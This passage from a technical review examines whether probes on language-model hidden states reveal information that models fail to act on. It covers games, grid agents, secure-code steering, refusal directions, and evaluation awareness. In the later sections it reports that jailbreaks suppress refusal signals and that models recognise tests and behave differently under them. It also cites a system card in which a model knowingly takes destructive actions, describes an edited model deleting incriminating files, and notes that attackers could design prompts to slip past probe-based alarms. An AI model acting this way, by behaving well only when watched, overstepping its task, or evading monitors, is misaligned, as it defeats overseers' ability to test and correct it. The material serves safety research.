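where dₖ is how much the change alters unit k, and gₖ is how sensitive the chosen output is to that unit. Suppose a new background raises two units by 1 each. An output with sensitivities 1 and −1 doesn't respond, because the contributions cancel, while an output with sensitivities 1 and 1 rises by 2. Both outputs draw on the same stored information. Shu calls this conditional readout. It goes with what Shu calls shared encoding, where separate groups of units each carry a recognisable trace of the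 same change.

To test this in a vision transformer, Shu picked two groups of 384 units, altered the background of 264 bird pictures, and weakened each group's response to the alteration by 10%. The table shows how this changed the average size of the background's effect on two comparisons between species, in hundred-thousandths of a logit (the raw score a model gives an answer).

| Weakened group | Coot or brambling | Black swan or ruffed grouse |
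|---|---|---|
| A | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| B | −7.64 | +40.50 |

Weakening group A made the first comparison more sensitive to the background and the second less sensitive, and weakening group B did the reverse. Shu read both comparisons from the same run, so the difference must come from how the later computation combines the units. The effects are tiny, partly because the edits were small, but they show that a group's role depends on which output one measures.

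Shu made identical edits to a feature that links names to colours in language models, and varied the wording of the question. With one wording, the edits moved Qwen2.5 towards the matching answer by an average of 0.0065 logits, and with another they moved it the other way by 0.0018 logits. The model still chose correctly between the two colours 82% of the time with the second wording, so it could still mostly do the task. In Llama 3.2, the effect did not reverse, but with one pair of colours it shrank to almost nothing. The two wordings also differ in length and in where the question falls, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

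A network may still use a feature that showed no effect when a researcher tested it with one prompt, at one token or on one output. Some states are idle, however. As in the counting model, editing the tokens other than CLS after the last layer of the vision transformer changed nothing for any of 1,024 images. Shu studied only finished models and leaves open how conditional readout develops during training.

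### Putting an idle feature to use

In the film-review network, a single update to one weight can activate the idle length feature. Suppose v is zero and training continues on data where short reviews count as unfavourable. For the short, warm review with a = 2 and b = −40, the score is 2 and the correct answer is now −1. The error e is 3, so the gradient for v, e·b, is 3 × −40 = −120. If training moves v by a thousandth of this in the opposite direction, v becomes 0.12. Length then contributes 0.12 × −40 = −4.8, and the score falls to −2.8. The output has changed from positive to negative, although the network has not learned anything new about length.

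The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Waterbirds networks. The last layer has about 4,000 of each network's roughly 24 million weights, and retraining that layer was enough to make the bird affect the output more than the background did. Something similar may have happened in the Pythia models, whose answers improved long after probes could detect the relevant property.

This shortcut works only for information the network still contains. When Hermann and Lampinen's network relied on the easy feature, even nonlinear decoders recovered little of the hard feature from its last hidden layer. Further training would have to change the earlier layers as well before the network could use the hard feature.

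## Models that encode a better answer than they act on

The Waterbirds networks would have made fewer mistakes if they had relied more on the information they already encoded about the birds. Researchers look for the same pattern in language models by comparing what a probe reads from a model's hidden state with the answer or action that follows. The model needs no tool call to get this information, unlike an agent that fails to query its memory program.

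*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early example. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations identified true answers more accurately than the model gave them. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled answers to similar questions. The gap shows that a little training can extract a better answer, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't give that answer.

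### Surprising answers about cause and effect

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested models on 80 questions about cause and effect in which the prompt describes a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained only on questions that agree with common sense, recovered the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The gap was about as wide in a model with 72 billion weights as in one with 0.5 billion.

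To find out whether the models use this information, Ding and Zhang compared Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on pairs of commonsense questions, "does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?". Projecting out the direction that separates such pairs removed 96% of the difference between the predictions, while projecting out a random direction removed none. On the surprising questions, however, shifting the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole state with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But this replacement took place at layer 27, close to the output, where the state already holds most of what decides the answer, so the causal information may not have been responsible for the corrections.

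Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked ordinary yes-or-no questions and 98.8% when asked to choose between two labelled options, one with an arrow from cause to effect and one with the arrow reversed. The model could therefore act on the information, at least when the format made the choice explicit.

It is less clear how much of the original gap is real. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels partly track the form of the question, so the probe may have detected the question's phrasing instead of what the prompt implied. They rely on a stricter test, with descriptions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On that test, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's own answers were both right in every case, which supports the probe but shows no gap. Probes fitted on one wording also averaged only 67% on others.

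### Reading an opponent's strategy

Games give a clearer standard because researchers know the hidden facts and can often calculate the value of acting on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games.

| Game | How it works | What the player must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination | How often the opponent plays A and B |
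| Generalized Kuhn Poker | Three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds | The opponents' cards |
| The Chameleon | Four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, which one of them doesn't know | The secret word, or which player doesn't know it |

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also asked each model directly for the same information. They compared the two methods on the four quantities in the table and on the equilibrium of a matrix game, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. The probes were more accurate than the models' reports for every quantity except the secret word. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they measured how closely the hidden state matched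 the model's own representation of each word.

A probe might do well by combining facts from the prompt that the hidden state preserves. Sobotka and colleagues checked this in Llama by training a linear predictor on the raw game information, including past actions and payoffs. This predictor stayed near chance at identifying the equilibrium and which of two described types the opponent belonged to, while the probe did much better. The raw predictor did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is unsurprising because counting the opponent's past moves already gives a good estimate.

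The first comparison shows that the hidden state makes some quantities easier to read, though a copy of the model with random weights would be a stricter baseline.

The decoded estimates also became less responsive as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds on the first type by 0.28/0.63, or about 0.44. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

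### What better play would have been worth

In the matrix games, the researchers used the probe to decode the opponent's strategy, then calculated the best response to it, the action with the highest expected payoff. Playing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

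The 95% figure can make the models' play sound worse than it was. Suppose action A scores 8 points against A and 2 against B, action B always scores 4, and the opponent plays A 70% of the time. Playing A then averages 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points. A model that plays A with probability 0.9 averages 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.98. Always playing A would average 0.22 points more, so this game would count among the 95% even though the model makes the better choice 90% of the time.

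The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between choosing at random and playing optimally. With two actions, this means Llama gave the better one a probability of about 67%, on an average that gives more weight to games where the choice matters more. Sobotka and colleagues report that their conclusion also holds for each model's single most likely action. But a player can improve on that action only when it is the worse of the two, which could hardly be true in 95% of Llama's games.

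Part of the loss comes from Llama's bias toward the label "A". Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A", but much less when it was labeled "B". The bias stayed with the letter A when the researchers listed B first. A model with this bias will lose points no matter how well it has estimated the opponent's strategy.

The 95% result also concerns the one quantity that the raw predictor could estimate almost as well as the probe. A player who counted the opponent's past moves and chose the best response would probably gain much of the same benefit. The result is therefore good evidence that the models made poor use of information they were given, but weaker evidence that they computed something in their hidden states and then didn't use it.

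Newer models do better in the simplest games. The researchers could not read GPT-5.4 mini's hidden states, so they used its stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have improved its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

### Changing the belief or stating it in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded information affects the models' choices by steering the hidden state along the probe's direction, for example towards an opponent who plays A more often. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it produced when the opponent really had that strategy. This happened in about 70% of matrix games, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Steering also had no clear effect in The Chameleon, but there the researchers used the same word-matching method that had performed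 poorly as a probe.

The matrix-game result doesn't show how much the models rely on the direction in ordinary play, because the researchers tried multiples between 1 and 20 for the strength of the push and used the one that worked best on other games.

The researchers then wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' choices considerably and partly corrected their preference for the letter A, but it did not consistently raise payoffs in any of the three games. If the only problem had been that later layers could not access the information, stating it in words should have helped more.

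One possible reason is that the models had to answer immediately. A player of a matrix game who has an accurate belief about the opponent still has to combine it with four payoffs and compare the results, but the prompt told the model to reply with a single letter. The reasoning models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly avoided the bias towards particular letters. The researchers saw Claude state its beliefs about the opponent in its written reasoning before choosing.

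Stated beliefs can help a stronger model in a simpler game. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on hide-and-seek, where the seeker tries to match the opponent's choice and the hider tries to avoid it. When GPT-5.4 was given the simulated opponent's actual beliefs, it made the best choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without them. These beliefs were correct, whereas those in the other study came from imperfect probes, and hide-and-seek requires much less calculation. The two results are compatible and suggest that how well a model can use a stated belief depends on how accurate the belief is and how hard the remaining step is.

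### A formula for the belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, proposed a way to measure how far an action falls short of what a decoded belief supports. Let q(s) be the probability that a probe gives to each possible state s, such as each position on a map, and let V(s, a) be the value of taking action a in that state. The belief-action gap for the chosen action a is

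R = max over a′ of Σ q(s)V(s, a′) − Σ q(s)V(s, a)

where both sums run over all states. The first term is the expected value of the best action under the decoded belief, and the second is the expected value of the action the agent took. If the agent took the best action, R is zero.

Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to the key being on the agent's left and 0.2 to it being on the right. Reaching the key is worth 10 and moving away from it is worth 0, so the expected value is 8 for moving left and 2 for moving right. If the agent moves right, R = 8 − 2 = 6.

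An agent that knew where the key was would get 10, so certainty would be worth another 2 points. Okcu and colleagues call this second quantity I, the value of perfect state information. R and I add up to the expected regret, which is 8 here.

R depends on the precision of the belief as well as on the action. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, moving left would be worth 6 and moving right 4. Moving right would then give R = 2 and I = 4, so R would be two-thirds lower for the same action.

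### A smaller gap after reasoning

The researchers applied the formula to gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step, so the model didn't need to remember anything. For each decision, they compared the action the model chose after written reasoning with the one it chose when forced to answer immediately.

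The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The key and door probes were linear, but the position probe was a small neural network. The value the model assigns to each state is unknown, so the researchers inferred it from the model's actions. They assumed that the probability of an action rises with the value of the state it leads to, and fitted the values that best explained the model's choices.

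| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact position decoded | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The position figures cover only combinations of position, key and door that were not in the probes' training data. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's actions closer to what its decoded beliefs favoured without making those beliefs more precise. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 when they counted only the 2,465 decisions where all the probes were right.

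The two-state example suggests some caution about this conclusion, because a blurrier belief can lower R and raise I. A rise in I offsets half of the fall in R. For the held-out states, it offsets almost three-quarters, and total regret falls only from 0.700 to 0.670.

The inferred values add further uncertainty because the researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps are not strictly in the same units. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. An action that the values fail to predict will often look like a mistake, so R may have fallen partly because the second set of values fitted better.

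The drop in decoded precision may not mean that the model lost track of its position, either. The model usually chose its final action about halfway through its reasoning, so its position may no longer have mattered much to what it was writing by the last few tokens, where the researchers applied the probe.

More direct evidence comes from asking the model about the grid. In three decisions where it chose to move into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers also asked six questions about its surroundings throughout its reasoning. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one, all six answers were still correct. The questions covered only nearby walls, the key and the door, so the model could still have been wrong about the route.

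### Which edits changed the action

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's next move by editing either its written reasoning or its hidden states.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from a different decision, placed after the original prompt | 60–67% probability for the other decision's action, 13–17% for the original one |
| A sentence saying that the second-choice action is correct | Model switches in 62.5% to 100% of cases, less often when it is already confident |
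| A neutral sentence | Preferred action changes in 9.6% of cases |
| Steering along a direction linked to an action | Intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random direction |
| Replacing a small part of the hidden state | Never produces the intended action |
| Replacing the whole hidden state of up to 12 reasoning tokens at one layer | Intended action in 20.8% of cases at the best layer |

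The written reasoning clearly affects the action. But the added sentence states that a particular move is correct, so it tests whether the model follows what appears to be its own conclusion, not whether it uses its belief about where it is. A better test of that belief would be to add a false statement about the agent's position and check whether the action changes to match.

The failed edits to the hidden states are also weak evidence about beliefs. Okcu and colleagues chose where to edit because a probe there could predict how strongly the model favoured one action over the others, but they then tried to change a different property, which action it favoured. Even replacing the whole state at one layer left the written reasoning in place, and later layers could still access it through the other layers' records of those tokens. The researchers accept that the information may still have a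 causal role.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

A probe may find information that the model never uses when it acts. Calling that information a belief is misleading, because a person's beliefs normally help explain what the person does. If the model acts on a different representation, a weak effect from steering along the probe's direction shows only that the researchers steered the wrong representation.

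Sobotka and colleagues answer this objection by saying that they use "belief" in a limited sense. They mean the estimate of a hidden fact that a linear probe can recover just before the model acts. They don't assume that the model uses this estimate. If the model acts through a different representation that makes less use of the same information, they count that as one way the belief-action gap can arise.

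They add that the model can easily access the information. Attention, the MLP layers and the output step all begin by applying linear maps to the hidden state, so anything a linear probe can read is available to the next operation. This shows that the model could use the information, but it may not, just as the film-review network's output step has access to the review's length but multiplies it by zero.

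Their strongest reply is that the payoff comparison doesn't involve editing the hidden state. Acting on the decoded estimate would have led to better play, whatever the model was doing internally. I think this successfully defends the claim about payoffs, but it doesn't justify the word "belief".

The same comparison would favour a simple count of the opponent's moves in the prompt, and nobody would call that count the model's belief.

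Sobotka and colleagues also point out that the gap appears when they use the models' stated beliefs, which require no probe, so a badly chosen probe direction can't explain that result. However, a model states its belief in a separate run, when asked a different question, and Okcu and colleagues warn that such questions may bring out information that played no part in the original decision.

One of the game results suggests that the models sometimes act without using the decoded estimate of the opponent's type. Probes had the most trouble identifying the type when the two possible types differed only in their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, more often than when the type was easier to decode. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have chosen an action directly from the opponent's past moves and the payoffs.

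The evidence therefore shows only that the models' hidden states contained information that would have supported better actions, which is a narrower claim than the word "belief" implies. To show that a model acts against a belief, researchers would first need to show that changing the belief normally changes the action. In Llama, the opponent's type becomes much easier to read at around layer 30, and the model's action becomes easier to predict in layers 35 to 40. Researchers could replace the part of the layer 30 state that encodes the type with the same part from a game with the same payoffs but a different opponent, then check whether the action becomes the best response to that opponent.

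### Signs that a model's own code is wrong

A model that writes a faulty program might also hold information about the fault. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.881. Adjusting for prompt length lowered the AUROC only to 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

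This probe may mostly detect how hard a task is for the model. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so its reading is the same for every attempt at that task. It can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one or locate a bug that hasn't been written yet. It could still help a programmer decide which tasks need more careful review.

Comparing finished programs for the same task avoids this problem. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work in which a signal from the hidden states ranked correct programs above incorrect ones, while the model's output probabilities and stated confidence did not. But such programs can also differ in style, and a probe could learn to recognise style instead of correctness. In the paper's example, the correct program adds up numbers in a single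 expression, while the incorrect one uses a loop and different variable names. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a more specific test, which uses the hidden states of successive code tokens to look for the faulty lines.

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on pairs of secure and vulnerable programs covering nine types of flaw. The probes distinguished secure from vulnerable programs much better than the models did when asked, and the models' answers were often no better than guessing. The comparison favours the probes, since each learned from about 50 to 150 labelled examples and the prompts contained only four.

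The researchers then used the probes while the model was writing. At each token, if the probe for flaw j indicates vulnerable code, their method changes the hidden state s to

s + α(t)Δⱼ

where Δⱼ is a correction towards secure code and α(t) shrinks as the model writes more tokens. One way to calculate Δⱼ is to subtract the average hidden state for vulnerable examples from the average for secure ones. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this raised the rate of secure code by 8.9% and the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt by 2.1%.

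Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) also steered models along a direction calculated from secure and insecure examples. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, they report better results than earlier methods on several security benchmarks. They describe the models as "often aware" of flaws while writing insecure code, because the hidden states line up with the security direction as the model writes. This shows that the flaw can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model has recognised it as something to avoid.

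Steering might improve code by adding habits common in secure code, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had computed a warning and not used it. Researchers could test this with Yu and colleagues' method by applying the same corrections at random tokens instead of when the probe detects a flaw. If the code improved just as much, the probe's warnings would not be contributing to the improvement.

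Other features have a strong and specific effect on the code a model writes. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, edited the internal states that carry a programming request. They could change which function a model implemented, or which programming language it used, using edits estimated from other languages or functions. The resulting programs had to pass six tests. This sets a higher standard for research on code errors, because the edits produced a particular working program rather than just raising an average score.

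A similar experiment could connect this work to the unused variables in AI-written code. Researchers could have a model complete the same program many times and train a probe to predict, when the model assigns a variable, whether the finished program will use the value. If the probe beat a baseline given only the code so far, they could steer the model towards using the value and run tests to see whether the program improved. An improvement would indicate that the unused value was a forgotten result rather than a harmless leftover, a distinction that a dead-store warning cannot make.

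## What an overseer can infer from a probe or from source code

An overseer, such as a safety team at an AI company or a programmer reviewing AI-written code, usually wants to know what a system will do in untested situations. A probe reading or a line of code can seem to show this. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in networks, but Barez and colleagues still see a need for caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of such information.

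### "The model represents the danger, so it will act on it"

If a chat model refuses to explain how to build a bomb because it detected the danger, a probe that detects danger should also predict refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by comparing a model's hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished.

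The model's mistakes were the most informative cases. When the model accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled the states for harmful requests it refused. By the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, its hidden state looked more like the states for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The hidden state therefore seems to reflect first whether the request is harmful and then whether the model will refuse it.

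Zhao and colleagues calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2 the two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". This suggests that the refusal direction produces words of refusal rather than making the request seem more dangerous.

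Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. The model then helps even though it represents the request as harmful, so inferring refusal from the harmfulness signal fails in the cases that worry an overseer most.

A later test supports the separation but not all the evidence for it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked other models the same question about harm. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test to compare the harm direction with a random direction of the same size, the harm direction reversed no answers.

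Reblitz-Richardson also studied which information refusal depends on. The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests to OLMo-3-7B, one morally acceptable and the other not. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal signal from one request to the other just before the reply, using only a few of the directions that distinguish moral content. The table shows how much of the effect of copying the full signal each partial copy reproduced.

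| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions had a growing effect on OLMo's moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. OLMo seems to refuse based on a narrow cue of harm, without using most of the moral information it uses when someone asks for its judgement. But with only 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the main comparison between judgement and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, so the gap could be due to chance.

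Other models differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals draw on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and its decision was still open when the reasoning began. It refused a harmless request in all seven cases where its reasoning was started with an argument that the request was dangerous, and complied with a harmful request in six of ten cases where the starting argument was that the request was innocent. For a model like this, a correct reading of danger at the end of the prompt does not determine whether the model will refuse.

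The problem extends beyond refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on how they performed in tests, says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that analysis of its internal states indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. An overseer who detects "this is wrong" in the model's internal states therefore can't conclude that it will hold back.

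Developers may be able to make the inference more reliable. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that increases the harmfulness direction's influence on the refusal direction. An overseer would still need to test this coupling on jailbreaks that the training did not include.

### "The probe fires, so we can switch the behaviour off"

An overseer can use a probe's direction to detect a behaviour, steer the model away from it, or suppress it by projecting the direction out. Developers often check that a direction works for detection and steering, then assume that it controls the behaviour.

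In 2026 an independent researcher tested detection, steering and silencing on refusal and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The tests used Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, among other models, and two common ways of finding a direction. One subtracts the average hidden state without the behaviour from the average with it, and the other is logistic regression, a standard method of fitting a linear probe. Nearly every direction detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering also worked. Silencing the behaviour by projecting out the direction was much less reliable. In Gemma-2, projecting out the difference between averages raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points when it should have lowered it, while the direction from logistic regression worked. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the difference between averages worked and the direction from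 logistic regression did not.

The researcher attributes this to the averages differing for irrelevant reasons. If harmful requests in the data happen to be more formal, the difference between averages points partly towards formality. Correcting for the largest source of variation within each group changed the result in Gemma-2 from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 17. The researcher then proposed a rule that uses the cosine between the corrected and uncorrected directions to choose one of them. The rule selected a direction that silenced the behaviour in 17 of 22 combinations of model, behaviour and training stage, and correctly gave a warning in the other five. But the researcher set the cosine cutoff using the same 22 combinations, so the rule still needs testing on new ones.

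Silencing can also fail to show that the model uses a direction. Suppose a request's extent along a direction is 3 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless, and the model refuses whenever this number is above −0.5. The direction detects harm perfectly, and steering works, because subtracting 4 from a harmful request's number gives −1 and the model complies. But silencing sets the number to 0, which is above −0.5, so the model still refuses harmful requests and starts refusing harmless ones too. Someone who measured only the refusal rate on harmful requests would conclude that the direction didn't matter, although it alone determines the decision in this example. Setting the number to −1, its value for harmless requests, would avoid the mistake.

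Extra copies of the information cause the same false negative in real models. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant's persona, found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect, so the study steered in both directions instead.

A careful silencing test needs several controls. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies a direction linked to models abandoning their answers, includes some good ones. The researchers project the direction out at every layer so that a later layer can't restore it. Since this also changes some of the model's first answers, they compare only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the edit. To control for general damage, they also test removing a direction that failed their earlier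 checks.

An overseer who silences a direction to switch off one behaviour may damage another, even when the silencing works. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, and refusals fell from 25% to zero while accuracy on moral judgements barely changed (75% before, 73% after). But in Llama-3.1-8B, the best edit of this kind lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%.

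### "The model can tell it is being tested, so its good behaviour is due to that"

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results mean less if a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Many models seem to recognise tests. Some mention the test in their written reasoning, and probes can often distinguish hidden states in test-like situations from those in ordinary use. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a probe's reading doesn't necessarily predict whether a model will mention a test, or how strongly the information it detects will affect the model's output. To find out whether recognising a test causes the good behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test and see if its behaviour changes.

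The effect of steering a model can depend on how strong the steering is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports almost no effect from steering three models at a single layer. Steering an 8-billion-weight model at several layers changed its results on three tasks, including a 7.5-point change in how often harmful requests succeeded. Steering along random directions had no effect.

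Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* gives the most detailed account from an AI company. The company's researchers found directions and features related to artificial or suspicious situations and weakened them while the model worked through scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files without leaving a record. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers weakened one of the directions, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

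The size of the effect varied widely between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, every response from the unedited model stated that the model was being tested, and none contained misconduct. Weakening the directions raised misconduct to one to a few cases in 50. On a test about financial crimes, only 10% of the unedited model's responses mentioned a test, and the misconduct rate stayed at zero after the edits. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, cites a larger rise for Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 8%.

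The sabotage result is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the edited model misbehaved three times in 50 and the unedited one never did, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the same scenarios. Recognizing the test therefore explains at most a small part of the improvement between the two models, unless the edited model could still often recognize it.

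Anthropic also ran 50 open-ended scenarios in which another model simulated the user and the environment. Weakening a feature for "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of bad behaviour clearly more than weakening random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary, describes a similar result in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse.

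Weakening a direction may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary runs, so Anthropic also looked at unedited responses. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 answered each of 100 tempting prompts ten times. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, feature activity predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This suggests the features have some influence in normal use, but they explain very little of the variation. Anthropic adds that this could happen without the model scheming, since signs of a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

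In all these experiments, the edited directions may combine recognising a test with something else. If a direction for "this is a test" also points partly towards "refuse", weakening it will reduce refusals even if the model never refuses because of the test. Anthropic considered this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to measure the overlap in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing. They studied neurons, the individual numbers inside the model's MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activity. The researchers looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences of reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that didn't. They then held each of these neurons at its average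 activity in the sentences that didn't mention a test. Doing this to 5,000 neurons almost eliminated mentions of a test.

It also made the model refuse less, even when there was no mention of a test to remove. On questions where the model said nothing about a test either way, holding 30,000 neurons steady lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for random neurons. To find out why, the researchers repeated the edit in a form that left each layer's contribution along the refusal direction unchanged. If A is the refusal rate with no edit, B the rate with the plain edit and C the rate with the form that protects refusal, then

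B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The first difference measures what the neurons contribute directly to the refusal direction. The researchers split the second difference by whether the model's original reasoning had mentioned a test.

| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Other changes where the model had mentioned a test | 4–10% |
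| Other changes where it had not, including any unspoken recognition | 39–47% |

The value in the second row is small enough that it could be zero, so what the model writes about being tested seems to have little effect on whether it refuses. Overseers who count such mentions may therefore be measuring something that matters less than the internal state behind them.

It is harder to say how much of the refusal depends on recognising the test. Feng and colleagues treat the direct contribution as separate from recognition, but a neuron might become active because a request looks like a test, and then push the model towards refusing. That contribution would appear entirely in the table's first row, although recognising the test caused the refusal. To check for this, an overseer could present each request in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and measure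 whether the neurons' contribution to refusal changes.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal states of a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, can also largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. On this evidence, an overseer who finds that a model recognises a test should trust the test less, but should not assume the model would behave badly outside it.

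### Using a probe only as an alarm

Much of this matters less if the overseer only wants to know when to look more closely. A probe that reads an unused feature can still warn of dangerous requests, as long as the feature is reliably present when a request is dangerous.

Zhao and colleagues built such an alarm, called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's hidden state is closer to those for harmful or harmless requests. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. They report that Latent Guard flagged 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. An alarm that flagged every request would score 100% on this test, so false alarms matter too. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which suggests that it wasn't flagging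 everything.

An unused feature may have an advantage for monitoring. To make the model comply, a jailbreak has to weaken whatever refusal depends on, but it can leave other features undisturbed. A probe may therefore still read an unused feature correctly while the model complies. This works only until attackers learn about the probe and design prompts to avoid it.

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, but a probe can also detect information that the model leaves out of it. This has become more important because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

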